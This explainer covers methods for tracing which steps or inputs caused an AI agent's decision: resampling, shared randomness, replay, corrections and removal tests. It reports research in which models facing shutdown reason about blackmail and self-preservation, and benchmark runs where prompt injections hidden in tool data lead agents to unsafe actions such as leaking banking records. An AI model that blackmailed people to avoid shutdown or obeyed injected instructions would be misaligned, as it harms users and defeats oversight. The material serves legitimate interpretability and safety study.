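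For example, if 90 of 100 replays end in a refund, the 95 per cent interval for the true share runs from about 83 to 94 per cent.

Resampling measures how much the outcome depended on one random draw. The refund agent grants a refund in 92 per cent of draws, so resampling its decision rarely changes the outcome. The delivery company wants to know whether R or N made a refund so likely, which resampling doesn't reveal. To learn about N, the company has to replace the result of the memory search and run the agent from there.

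If an agent always takes the same action at a given step, resampling that step has an effect of exactly zero, however important the step is. Mahale therefore recommends reading each effect alongside the share of draws in which the action changed. If the action never changed, an effect of zero means that the test couldn't measure the step's influence.

### Why an irrelevant step can show an effect

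Suppose a support agent writes a greeting, decides whether to grant a refund, calls the payment tool and sends a confirmation. The agent is equally likely to grant or refuse the refund, however it words the greeting. In the recorded run, it granted the refund.

If an analyst resamples the greeting, the agent also has to make the decision again, and only half of the replays end in a refund. Resampling the greeting therefore appears to lower the refund rate by 50 percentage points, the same as resampling the decision. Resampling the payment call has no effect, because the agent has already decided by then.

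The size of the effect can't distinguish the greeting from the decision, so Shah instead picks the last step with a clear effect, meaning one whose confidence interval excludes zero. In this example, that step is the decision. He calls it the point of commitment because redoing any later step no longer changes the outcome.

Shah checked the rule on an artificial three-step model in which he had made the middle step decisive, and the rule picked that step. However, the answer can depend on the number of replays. Suppose resampling the payment call made the payment fail in 2 per cent of replays. Thirty replays would probably miss this, while several hundred would probably detect it and move the point of commitment to the payment call. The rule also identifies when the outcome became hard to change, which can be several steps after the agent read the information responsible. Mahale found that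 the rule often picks a different step from his own measure.

### Two steps that fail together

Resampling one step at a time also gives misleading totals when steps interact. Shah tested this with another artificial model, in which the outcome is bad only if the first two of three steps both go wrong. Each goes wrong 30 per cent of the time when drawn again, and the third step is irrelevant. In the recorded run, both went wrong:

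| Steps kept as recorded | Probability of a bad outcome |
|---|---|
| Neither of the first two | 0.09 |
| One of them | 0.30 |
| Both | 1.00 |

Resampling the first step also resamples the second, so the probability of a bad outcome falls from 1.00 to 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Resampling only the second step lowers it to 0.30, an effect of 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, more than the 0.91 from resampling everything. Shah's rule would select only the second step, although both were equally necessary.

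The Shapley value divides the 0.91 between the first two steps. Keeping the first step as recorded raises the probability by 0.21 if the second is free to change, and by 0.70 if the second is also kept. The first step's share is the average of these, 0.455, and the same calculation gives the second step an equal share. Using random orders of the steps, Shah's program estimated 0.44 for the first, 0.45 for the second and almost nothing for the third, for a total of 0.909.

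This takes much more computation than a Shapley value for retrieved passages, because each combination requires new agent runs instead of a single pass through the model. With ten steps, 20 random orders and ten runs per combination, the analyst needs about 2,000 runs. Reusing results when a combination recurs would avoid some of them. Shah chose not to do this, because it would hide the random variation between runs and make the confidence intervals too narrow.

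### Correcting a step instead of redrawing it

Some methods replace the recorded action with a better one. *CausalFlow* (2026) changes a step in a failed run, reruns all the later steps, and looks for the smallest change that turns the failure into a success.

Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Cascade*, did something similar with false statements. Their agent answered 141 of 346 questions about proteins incorrectly. One model checked the agent's claims against scientific papers and the web, another corrected the false ones, and the agent continued from the corrected step with its earlier context and memory unchanged. It then answered correctly in 65 of the 141 cases. Corrections led to the right answer in 36 per cent of the runs with a wrong fact, and in 49 per cent of those in which the agent had drawn the wrong conclusion from the right evidence.

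A successful correction doesn't prove that the original step caused the failure, because the agent might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. Feng and colleagues kept trying other corrections until one worked or they reached a limit, which made a success by chance more likely.

*ReplayRCA* measured this problem in agents that issued refunds, adjusted stock and answered customers in a simulated retailer's back office. When it restarted failed runs at a random step with the agent's original action, 27.7 per cent of the continuations succeeded. On another set of failures that the paper cites, unguided reruns fixed only 6.9 per cent. Because the rate varies so much, a company has to measure it for its own agent.

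In one of the retailer's runs, an agent handled a customer's compensation for late deliveries but failed to send a complete email. *ReplayRCA* asked 13 models to propose a single correction each. Some of their proposals, with five continuations for each arm, were:

| Correction | Successes after the correction | Successes after the original action |
|---|---|---|
| Send a better email at step 43 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
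| Look up a particular order at step 34 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Change a refund amount at step 42 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The first two corrections both appear to help, although they act nine steps apart, but five continuations are too few to compare them closely. As *ReplayRCA* points out, an agent that skips the policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40 can recover if either step is corrected. Replay can therefore identify several steps where a different action would have prevented the failure, without showing where the failure began.

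### Fresh and shared randomness

The greeting in the earlier example seemed to matter because the replay drew new random numbers for every later step. The replay can instead reuse the random numbers from the recorded run, so that a later step changes only if something in its context has changed.

Mahale compares the two approaches on an invented chain of four steps, each with a value of 0 or 1:

- Step 0 is a coin toss that affects nothing.
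- Step 1 is a retrieval, which returns 0 or 1 with equal probability.
- Step 2 is another coin toss that affects nothing.
- Step 3 is a tool call. It draws a random number *u* between 0 and 1, copies the retrieval's value if *u* is below 0.9, and reverses it otherwise.

The outcome is y = 0.5a₁ + 0.5a₃, where a₁ is the value of the retrieval and a₃ is the value of the tool call. The retrieval affects the outcome both directly and through the tool call. In the recorded run, the retrieval returned 1 and *u* was 0.77, so the tool call copied the retrieval's value and the outcome was 1.

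Consider what happens when an analyst resamples the retrieval, which then returns 0 half of the time:

- **With fresh randomness**, the tool call draws a new *u*. The outcome averages 0.5, which is 0.50 below the recorded outcome.
- **With shared randomness**, *u* remains 0.77, so the tool call always copies the retrieval. The outcome is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the effect is again −0.50.
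- **With the tool call held at 1**, the outcome is 0.5 or 1, which averages 0.75. The direct effect is −0.25.

The first two are total effects, because the later steps can respond. Mahale subtracts the direct effect from the total effect under shared randomness to get the mediated effect, which is the part that passes through later steps. Here it is −0.50 − (−0.25), or −0.25. The values for all four steps are:

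| Step | Total effect, fresh randomness | Total effect, shared randomness | Direct effect | Mediated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, irrelevant | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2, irrelevant | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

With fresh randomness, step 0 looks as important as the retrieval, because resampling it leads to a new retrieval. Mahale proves that the two scores are equal on every run of this chain, so extra replays can't separate them. Shared randomness can, because step 0 and the other irrelevant step then both score zero.

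Mahale resamples steps and rejects deletion. Deleting N from a recorded trajectory while keeping every later step as recorded has the same limit as the direct effect, because it leaves out any influence N had through those steps. This is why Macar and colleagues could delete a hint from the prompt and still find its influence in the reasoning they had kept.

A direct effect can depend on an unlikely combination of events. When the new retrieval returns 0, holding the tool call at 1 means assuming that the call reversed the retrieved value, which happens only one time in ten. Mahale recommends reporting how likely the fixed later actions would have been after the change. If they would have been very unlikely, the estimate describes a situation the agent would rarely reach.

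### When a decisive step scores zero

Now suppose that *u* was 0.95 in the recorded run. With shared randomness, the tool call reverses the retrieval in every replay:

| Retrieval | Tool call | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The outcome is 0.5 whichever value the retrieval returns, so the retrieval's total effect is exactly zero. The effect is also zero with fresh randomness, because the average outcome is still 0.5. But the retrieval's direct effect is 0.25 in size, because changing the retrieval while holding the tool call fixed changes the outcome.

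This happens whenever *u* is at least 0.9, which is about one run in ten. Mahale found it in 9.7 per cent of 20,000 simulated runs. More replays wouldn't help, because the direct and mediated effects cancel exactly.

Exact cancellation requires the two paths to have equal weight. If the retrieval had a weight of 0.4 and the tool call 0.6, then on a run where the retrieval returned 1 and the tool call reversed it, the direct effect would be −0.20 and the total effect +0.10. Partial cancellation can make an important step look minor and even reverse the sign of its effect.

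Mahale doesn't know how often this happens in real agents, and the chain is too simple to estimate a rate from. He does describe a realistic case in which a retrieved document could directly support approving an application and also cause a later checking step to raise a warning. An auditor who saw a total effect near zero might conclude that the document was irrelevant, even though it had pushed the decision in both directions.

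Opposing effects also make the percentage of an influence that was mediated misleading. In another version of the chain, where the tool call lowers the outcome, the retrieval has a total effect of +0.30 and a direct effect of −0.10. The mediated effect is then +0.40, or 133 per cent of the total. Mahale leaves the percentage undefined in such cases and reports how many he excluded.

### Sharing randomness in a language model

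Sharing randomness can also save many runs. Suppose one random number between 0 and 1 settles the refund decision. With R and N in the context, the agent grants a refund if the number is below 0.92, and without N it grants one if the number is below 0.90. If both runs use the same number, their decisions differ only when it falls between 0.90 and 0.92, and always in the same direction. About 400 such pairs would give the company an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, whereas with separate random numbers it would need about 3,200 runs under each condition.

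A real agent uses a random number for every token, and a change early in the run can alter how many tokens and steps follow. Fixing the random seed makes the software generate the same sequence of numbers, but if the altered run includes one extra search, each later decision gets a number that belonged to a different decision in the recorded run. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) finds that, in other kinds of simulation, this mismatch creates false links between unrelated events and distorts estimates of direct and indirect effects. Deriving each random number from a label for the event it belongs to prevents the mismatch, and Mahale recommends doing so for every step of an agent.

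Even a correctly matched random number may select a different token. In one common sampling method, the software divides the range from 0 to 1 into one interval per token, each as wide as that token's probability, and picks the token whose interval contains the number. If the first token becomes slightly less probable, the intervals after it shift.

Mahale measured the loss for pairs of artificial distributions that differed by 18 per cent. The best possible matching would select the same token 82 per cent of the time. Ordinary sampling with a shared number did so 63 per cent of the time in a test with 32 tokens, but only 0.4 per cent in another with 100,000, which is closer to the size of a real model's vocabulary. The best matching requires the probabilities from both runs, so the company would have to store them or compute them again. Mahale hasn't tested either method on a language model.

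*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) applies shared randomness to a language-model agent. It uses Gumbel-Max sampling, which adds a separate random number to each token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total. The analyst edits the prompt and reruns the model with the recorded random numbers. Because each token has its own number, changing one token's probability doesn't shift another token's interval. The agent's environment is also random, so the method trains a neural network to estimate the environment's part in the recorded run.

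No sampling method helps much once the two runs face different decisions, which can happen quickly. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes a test in which a web-browsing agent's chosen action was removed from its list of options. At the next step, the original and altered runs picked the same action only 28 per cent of the time. The pages they reached had a word overlap of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. Deleting one note from a memory search might cause less disruption, because this test forced the agent onto another path.

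### What can prevent an accurate replay

Model providers often can't reproduce an output exactly. Mahale cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Providers process requests in batches, and batch size affects how the hardware rounds its calculations. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may then differ.

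With software that removes the dependence on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The software doesn't guarantee identical answers on different hardware or after a software update. Shah found that a model running locally, with one request at a time and a fixed seed, replayed exactly. A company that rents its model usually can't control any of these conditions. It can replay the run with nothing changed, measure how much the results vary, and report only effects at least as large as that variation. If the provider has since updated the model, the replay tests a different agent from the one that made the decision.

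Tools with real effects cause another problem, since replaying the refund could pay the customer again. Shah's demonstrations use mock tools that return reproducible results, and *ReplayRCA* uses a simulated company that the program can restore to any earlier state. A real company could record every tool result and return it when the replayed agent makes the same call, but this fails when the removed input had redirected the agent. If removing N leads the agent to look up the refund policy, which it never opened in the recorded run, there is no recorded result to return, so the analyst has to supply one from a simulation or a copy of the company's systems.

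The outside world also changes between the decision and the investigation. By the time someone questions the refund, the parcel may have arrived, and a new lookup would return "delivered" instead of R. A replay without N would then differ from the original run in two ways, and the company couldn't tell which had changed the outcome. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, note that the text of a run isn't enough to reconstruct hidden state or a service that has since changed. The analyst also needs environment snapshots and the random seeds.

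How much the company needs to have saved depends on where the replay starts. To repeat only the final decision, it needs the recorded context and the same model. To restart at the memory search, it also needs the tracking system, the refund policy and the agent's memory as they were on the day of the refund.

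## The objection that removal gives the model unnatural inputs

Every removal test gives the model a context that it didn't receive in the recorded run. That context may be very different from the model's usual inputs, a mismatch that researchers call distribution shift. The output may then change because the context is strange, not because information is missing.

Suppose an analyst wants to test the note N. They delete the result of the agent's memory search from the record but leave the call that requested it. The agent now reads that it made a search, and then nothing. With invented probabilities:

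| What follows the memory search in the context | Probability of a refund |
|---|---|
| The note N | 0.92 |
| A message that the search found no notes | 0.90 |
| Nothing | 0.60 |

The deletion lowers the probability by 0.32. Only 0.02 of this comes from losing N, because the agent grants refunds almost as often when it learns there are no notes. The other 0.30 comes from the gap in the record. An analyst who had only the top and bottom rows would overstate N's effect by a factor of 16.

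### Retraining after removal

The objection became prominent in research on image classifiers. To test a method that ranks pixels by importance, researchers blanked out the top-ranked pixels and measured how far the classifier's accuracy fell. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that classifiers are not trained on such images. Accuracy might therefore fall because the pixels were informative, or only because the altered image was unlike the training images.

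They measured the difference on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their network classified 76.68 per cent of the unaltered images correctly. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of each image with a constant value, accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining tenth of each image still held most of the information needed, but the original network could hardly use it. By this measure, lost information accounts for about 13 of the 76 percentage points the original network lost, and distribution shift for the other 63.

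Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed retraining the model after every removal, which they called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They tested it on artificial data with 16 features, four of them informative, using the worst possible ranking, with the 12 uninformative features first. Accuracy fell quickly when they removed the top-ranked features without retraining, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained after each removal, accuracy held until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

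Retraining also has problems, because the new network may learn to use pixels that the original ignored. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, note that it can also learn the answer from the positions of the missing pixels. If a ranking method blanked out one shape in pictures of cats and another in pictures of dogs, the network could tell the animals apart by the shape alone. Jethani and colleagues instead train a single extra model on inputs with random parts hidden, so the pattern of gaps carries no information about the answer. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports another problem, a "blurriness bias" in ROAR's scores.

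Retraining wouldn't help the delivery company explain the refund. An agent retrained on records without such notes might decide differently, but it wouldn't be the agent that granted the refund.

### What people expect an explanation to show

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) make a similar point against Hooker and colleagues in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that when someone changes the input to a single trained model and its confidence drops, there is no doubt that the change caused the drop. Asking what would have happened if the altered input had been familiar means asking about another model with different training.

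Hase and colleagues still object to strange inputs, but for a different reason. People expect an explanation to reflect what a model has learned from its data. When an input is unlike that data, the output depends more on things people don't want an explanation to measure, such as the model's random starting weights. They call such explanations socially misaligned, because the explanations don't convey what people think they do.

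Their example is a model trained to label single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, the analyst replaces it with a placeholder token that stands for a hidden word and records the drop in probability. The placeholder never appeared in that training, so the model's response to it is largely arbitrary. Suppose two training runs both give "excellent" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but the first gives the placeholder 0.50 and the second gives it 0.80. The word's importance is 0.45 in the first model and 0.15 in the second, although both learned the same thing about it.

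Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) prove in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* that two models that agree on every realistic input can still get different attributions if the removal method produces unrealistic inputs. The attributions must match if the analyst replaces the removed inputs with values that realistically occur alongside the remaining ones.

Hase and colleagues' remedy is to train the model on altered inputs before anyone uses such inputs to explain its decisions. They add a second copy of every training example, with the same correct answer but most of its tokens removed at random. This lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by an average of 0.7 percentage points and raised accuracy on inputs with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points.

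They also compared five ways of removing tokens from text. In models without the special training, blocking attention to the tokens and replacing them with placeholders did the least harm. Accuracy was up to 4.7 points lower than with the best method when the tokens were deleted, and up to 10.5 points lower when their numerical representations were replaced with zeros. Averaging over plausible words predicted by another model, apparently the most natural option, was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, possibly because plausible words can bring in new information. After the special training, the differences between the methods they retested almost disappeared.

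These results come from BERT and RoBERTa, small models that classify short texts, with 20 to 80 per cent of the tokens removed. Deleting one note from a large model's context is a much milder change. The comparison still shows that "removing an input" can mean several things, so analysts need to report which method they used.

### Ablation inside networks and deletion in agents

Mahale does not delete steps from an agent's run, arguing that deletion takes the agent outside its normal conditions "in the same unprincipled way" as mean ablation. Researchers use mean ablation to study the internal parts of a neural network by replacing one component's output with its average over many inputs. If the output is always −1 or +1, for example, the average may be 0, a value that the later layers never normally receive.

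The analogy holds well when later steps rely on the removed step. Suppose the refund agent looked up the refund policy and then wrote "as the policy requires, I will refund the delivery charge". If an analyst deletes the lookup but keeps the sentence, the record contains a combination of events that no real run would produce, much as mean ablation creates a combination of signals that no real input would produce.

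The objection is weaker for retrieved documents than for network components. A network has a fixed set of components that all contribute to every output, so it never normally runs with one missing. But the number of documents in a context varies, and language models train on texts of many lengths and kinds, so a context with R but without N may be ordinary.

Mahale argues from the analogy and doesn't test deletion in a working agent. He cites his own companion study of network components, in which a claim reversed in 73.2 per cent of the pairs of analyses he compared. The analyses differed in seven kinds of defensible choice, only one of which was the ablation method. The figure is a good reason to report the method, but it doesn't show how much of the instability came from unnatural inputs.

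### Editing a model's own reasoning

More direct evidence comes from Macar and colleagues, who edited the written reasoning of language models. In one fictional scenario, the model learns that a company is about to shut it down and that the person responsible is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Another scenario involves whistleblowing. The researchers inserted sentences that might deter the model, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern.

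They took some of these sentences from people, some from other models, and some from the same model's reasoning in another run. They obtained the rest by resampling the next sentence at that exact point and keeping the versions with the intended meaning. They then examined the text immediately around the insertion:

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
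|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, another run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence without changing its plan. The models ignored resampled sentences at most about half as often as the others. In the blackmail scenario, though, resampling mostly increased acknowledgements and raised the share of changed plans by only 3 to 5 percentage points.

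The gap was wider in the final decisions. Handwritten and transplanted sentences barely changed how often the models resorted to blackmail or whistleblowing, while some types of resampled sentence eliminated this behavior. Part of the gap may be due to the sentences' content rather than their naturalness. A resampled expression of doubt can refer to the plan the model has just described, whereas a handwritten one may be too general to change the decision.

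Blanking out pixels in the image experiments made the classifier collapse, which exaggerated the pixels' importance, whereas here an out-of-place sentence often left the model's reasoning unchanged, which understated the sentence's importance. An analyst therefore can't correct for unnatural inputs by reducing every measured effect.

Macar and colleagues also found that when they removed a sentence from a model's reasoning, the model might express the same idea again a few sentences later. They counted how many times they had to resample before the idea stopped reappearing, and called this number the sentence's resilience. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts.

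When Macar and colleagues replaced a sentence once and let the model continue, all types of sentence seemed about equally important. But sentences that formed a plan had more effect than the others, and statements about self-preservation had almost none, when they counted only the runs in which the replaced sentence's idea never returned.

These findings apply only indirectly to removed documents. A sentence of reasoning normally follows from the one before it, so a sentence inserted from elsewhere stands out. A search result already comes from outside and needn't match the agent's reasoning. A model can also regenerate its own idea from the same context, but it usually can't reconstruct a private note it has never read.

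### Contexts that agents already meet

Retrieval returns different documents on different occasions. The refund agent would have decided from R alone if nobody had yet written N, if the search had ranked N lower, or if the company had filtered N out. An analyst can reproduce that context by deleting N along with its heading and number. If the context is strange enough to distort a removal test, it would also distort the agent's live decisions under the filter.

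Agents also often work from incomplete histories. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists compressing tool results and summarising histories among the common ways agent software manages a long context. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that answers business questions at a large e-commerce company in *TRACER*. The agent's tool results can fill hundreds of thousands of tokens, so they trained a small program to decide how much of each result to keep. The best of three shortening methods cut the agent's token use by 46 per cent compared with keeping everything, with comparable or better success.

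This program includes a predictor of how much harm each cut will do, which they checked by replay. They resumed the agent from saved snapshots with the chosen cuts, and again with one tool result restored in full, using three paired runs for each comparison. The predicted and measured harm had a rank correlation of 0.66, and the predictor got the direction right 84 per cent of the time. This kind of comparison is a good model for a removal test because neither input is especially unusual for an agent that routinely works from shortened results.

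Even when the remaining context is familiar to the model, a cut can change the agent's behaviour in unwanted ways. When a cut removed a detail that the TRACER agent needed, the agent often called the tool again. One simple method kept half of every tool result by dropping the clauses that were most predictable to a small model. The agent then used 21 per cent more tokens than with the full results, and only 62 per cent of its answers were correct, compared with 75 per cent when the trained program chose how much to keep. Similarly, if an analyst deletes N and lets the refund agent continue, the agent may search its memory again and retrieve N. To test the decision without N, the analyst also has to remove it from the memory store.

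Shortening a context can also change the outcome, regardless of what the deleted text contained. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) found that deleting all of an agent's past reasoning raised its average reward on 80 tasks from 0.627 to 0.718. It also found that small deletions could greatly change how many more steps the agent took. The shorter context matters little when the removed input is a one-line note, but removing a large database result could help the agent simply by leaving it less to read.

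The analyst can also leave the task intact. In tests with questions about documents, Hase and colleagues removed words from the document but never from the question, because the question specifies what to do with the document. For the refund, the analyst would keep the instructions, the customer's message and the list of tools, and remove N as a whole. If the instructions were deleted too, the agent might do something else entirely, and the analyst would learn little about N.

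### Choosing what to put in N's place

Resampling avoids unnatural text because the model writes the replacement itself, but it can't measure the effect of a step that the agent always repeats. If the agent repeats a step in 99 per cent of draws, an analyst needs about 5,000 draws to collect 50 alternatives.

Even ordinary cases take a lot of computation. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled solutions to mathematics problems and discarded any new sentence too similar to the original. They used 100 continuations per sentence, and the solutions averaged 144 sentences, so scoring every sentence of an average solution would take about 14,400 continuations.

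Resampling the agent also can't supply an alternative to N, because the agent didn't write N in this run. The analyst has to decide what the memory search would have returned instead. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) describes the same choice for actions. Comparing an action with a random one measures its contribution relative to random behaviour, while comparing it with the agent's usual behaviour measures whether this particular action mattered.

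Suppose that the tracking lookup had failed, so the refund agent had N but not R. It then grants a refund with probability 0.90. Suppose also that 5 per cent of all notes in the memory praise refunds, that half of the notes the search returns for late parcels do, and that any other note leaves the probability at 0.10:

| What replaces N | Probability of a refund | Measured effect of N |
|---|---|---|
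| No note | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| A random note from the whole memory | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| A random note that the search returns for late parcels | 0.50 | 0.40 |

All three figures are correct. The bottom row uses the most natural replacement, but it measures how N differed from what the agent would usually have read. If every note about late parcels praised refunds, the measured effect would be zero, even though the agent depended on such notes. So a company that wants to know whether customer ratings influenced the refund learns more by removing the note, or by replacing it with one that doesn't mention ratings.

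*Agents that Matter* (2026) found a similar difference in teams of AI agents. Removing an agent lowered the team's success in 91 per cent of the cases tested. Giving the agent a different underlying model had smaller effects, and raised success in 46 per cent of cases. The most important agents also differed between the two tests, because removal measures how much a team needs a role, while replacement measures how much that role depends on a capable model. When deletion and replacement give different results for N, both results may likewise be correct, because the two methods measure different things.

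### What the analyst removes

How seriously to take the objection depends largely on the unit removed:

| Unit removed | What remains | Risk of an unnatural context |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Broken grammar, or a different meaning | High |
| Sentence | Readable text, perhaps with a "this" that refers to nothing | Moderate, and higher if many sentences go |
| Retrieved document | A shorter list of results | Low, if no later text refers to it |
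| Tool result without its call | A call with no answer | Very high |
| Tool call and its result | A shorter history | Low to high, depending on what later steps mention |
| Whole step, with later steps kept | Actions that may rely on a missing event | High |

Deleting single tokens can also cause the opposite problem, in which the new text looks natural but means something else. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a hospital note that a patient "denies chest pain". Without "denies", the note still reads like an ordinary medical record but now indicates that the patient has chest pain.

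For sentences, the strength of the objection also depends on how many are removed. In ContextCite's example with 98 source sentences, the method would remove about 49 at once. This leaves a much choppier text than leave-one-out does, so the objection applies more strongly to ContextCite.

A tool call without its result is the clearest example of an unnatural input. Agent software normally adds a result or an error message after each call, so the model rarely receives a call with neither. The model may repeat the call, apologise for a fault or invent a result, and none of these reactions would show what the missing text contributed. Chen and colleagues avoid this by treating a call and its result as one component. However, their leave-one-out test keeps every later component, so if the tracking lookup is removed, the agent's later remark that "the tracking page shows a delay" could remain.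 The context would then be inconsistent and would still contain the fact that the analyst meant to remove.

Taking away a whole tool removes what the tool does as well as the information it provides. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026) separates these effects in an agent that writes database queries. Let A be the agent's success rate with the tool, C its success rate without it, and S its success rate when a read-only substitute provides the same information but can't do anything else. Then

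A − C = (A − S) + (S − C)

where A − S is the effect of losing the tool's operation and S − C is the effect of losing its information. The split is clean only if the substitute reveals exactly what the tool did. To apply it to the refund agent, the company could disable the memory search and paste the notes it would have returned into the context.

For teams of agents, *The Trace Is the State* (2026) gives an upper limit on the bias from replacing one agent's action with no action. The bias in the expected value of a later decision is at most the range of possible values multiplied by the total variation distance between what the later agent reads with and without that action. This distance is the largest change that removing the action makes to the probability of any event defined by what the later agent reads. If values run from 0 to 1 and the distance is 0.05, the bias is at most 0.05.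 If the deleted message never reaches the later agent, the bias is zero.

### Checks on a removal test

An analyst can measure how much of an effect comes from the gap by adding a neutral replacement, such as a note of the same length and format that is unrelated to refunds. In the example at the start of this section, the neutral replacement is the message that the search found no notes.

The choice of neutral text can affect the conclusion. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) studied how irrelevant text before a question changes a model's internal support for different answers. It compared the irrelevant text both with no added text and with neutral filler of the same token length. Support for words from the irrelevant text rose in both comparisons, but whether support for the correct answer fell depended on the comparison. An analyst who gets the same result from deletion and from two or three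 different fillers can be more confident that the result is about N.

Placebo removals show how large an effect can be when the deleted text doesn't matter. Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to tabular data in *BASED-XAI*. They added four columns of random numbers and treated any real column that scored below them as probably unimportant. They also trained a model on shuffled answers. If removing features made the original model perform worse than the one trained on shuffled answers, they suspected that the inputs had become too strange to interpret.

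For the refund, the analyst could delete 19 irrelevant notes of similar length, one at a time, and compare the results with the deletion of N. If N were no different from the others, it would have only a 1 in 20 chance of having the largest effect. Suppose deleting the irrelevant notes changed the probability of a refund by up to 0.03 in either direction. The 0.02 change for N would then be too small to distinguish from the effect of deleting any note. The placebo arm in *ReplayRCA* instead reinserts the agent's original action, so it controls for randomness but not for the effect of leaving a gap in the input.

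The analyst should also read what the agent does after the removal. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) disabled parts of models that had to choose between an answer from memory and one from the context, and counted how often the output matched neither. The rate stayed fairly low, and in the one model where it rose, the results followed the same trend with those outputs excluded. For the refund agent, the analyst would count the runs in which it repeats the search or reports an error instead of granting or refusing the refund. The log-probability of the recorded refund can't be used to identify these runs, because it falls whether the agent would now refuse or just repeat the search.

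Finally, an analyst can compare a suspect method with resampling where both are possible. Bogdan and colleagues stopped a model from attending to one sentence at a time, but worried that this might cause unnatural behaviour, so they compared the resulting scores with those from resampling. The two sets of scores correlated positively in 19 of 20 solutions, though the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences close together. The researchers consider this substantial because the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. The correlation is still too weak to justify relying on either score alone for a particular sentence.

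## How far the methods disagree, and why

Two methods can attribute the same decision to different causes even when neither is wrong. Two comparisons show most clearly how far methods can disagree, one on more than a thousand agent runs and one on an artificial chain simple enough to work out by hand.

### Leave-one-out against gradual revealing

Chen and colleagues tested both leave-one-out and the method of Qian and colleagues, which reveals the history one component at a time, on their labelled agent runs. The 1,351 runs come from three existing test suites. AgentDojo hides malicious instructions in the data that tools return. Agent3Sigma Stage spreads attacks over several turns of conversation, and Agent3Sigma Canary gives the agent real tools and files.

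The runs end in three ways. In 409 the agent did what the user had asked, in 532 it did something unsafe, such as disclosing banking records, and in 410 it refused. Each run has a label that names one earlier component as the primary cause. Chen and colleagues counted how often each method ranked that component first, and also calculated the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which gives partial credit for second place and below. The scores cover 1,349 of the runs:

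| Outcome | Test suite | Runs | First place, leave-one-out | First place, gradual revealing | MRR, leave-one-out | MRR, gradual revealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the task | AgentDojo | 409 | 37.2% | **62.1%** | 0.65 | **0.80** |
| Unsafe action | AgentDojo | 231 | **60.2%** | 35.1% | **0.74** | 0.56 |
| | Stage | 186 | **59.7%** | 31.2% | **0.75** | 0.53 |
| | Canary | 114 | 32.5% | **36.8%** | 0.53 | **0.60** |
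| | All three | 531 | **54.1%** | 34.1% | **0.70** | 0.56 |
| Refusal | Stage | 308 | **71.4%** | 13.0% | **0.80** | 0.49 |
| | Canary | 101 | **64.4%** | 22.8% | **0.77** | 0.56 |
| | Both | 409 | **69.7%** | 15.4% | **0.79** | 0.51 |
| All | | 1,349 | **53.7%** | 36.9% | **0.71** | 0.62 |

Leave-one-out does better than gradual revealing overall, but only because of the mix of runs. On ordinary tasks it does worse by 25 percentage points. Chen and colleagues write that ordinary tasks were easier than the other two kinds for both methods, but by their figures this is true only of gradual revealing, and leave-one-out did worst on ordinary tasks.

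These scores compare each method with the labels, not with the other method, but the difference between the two scores gives a minimum for how often the methods disagreed. One method matched the label for 69.7 per cent of refusals and the other for 15.4 per cent, so they must have named different components in at least 54 per cent. The minimum is 25 per cent for ordinary tasks, 20 per cent for unsafe actions and 32 per cent overall. The true figures could be much higher, since the methods may also have named different components when both were wrong.

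The results also depend on how far the labelled cause was from the action:

| Outcome | Position of the labelled cause | Runs | First place, leave-one-out | First place, gradual revealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the task | Immediately before the action | 117 | 100% | 100% |
| | Further back | 292 | 12.0% | **46.9%** |
| Unsafe action | Immediately before | 189 | **85.2%** | 41.3% |
| | Further back | 342 | **36.8%** | 30.1% |
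| Refusal | Immediately before | 205 | **94.6%** | 18.0% |
| | Further back | 204 | **44.6%** | 12.7% |

The perfect scores in the top row mean little, because in those runs only the system instructions and the user's request came before the action. In the other runs, leave-one-out found the cause of the action in ordinary tasks about one time in eight.

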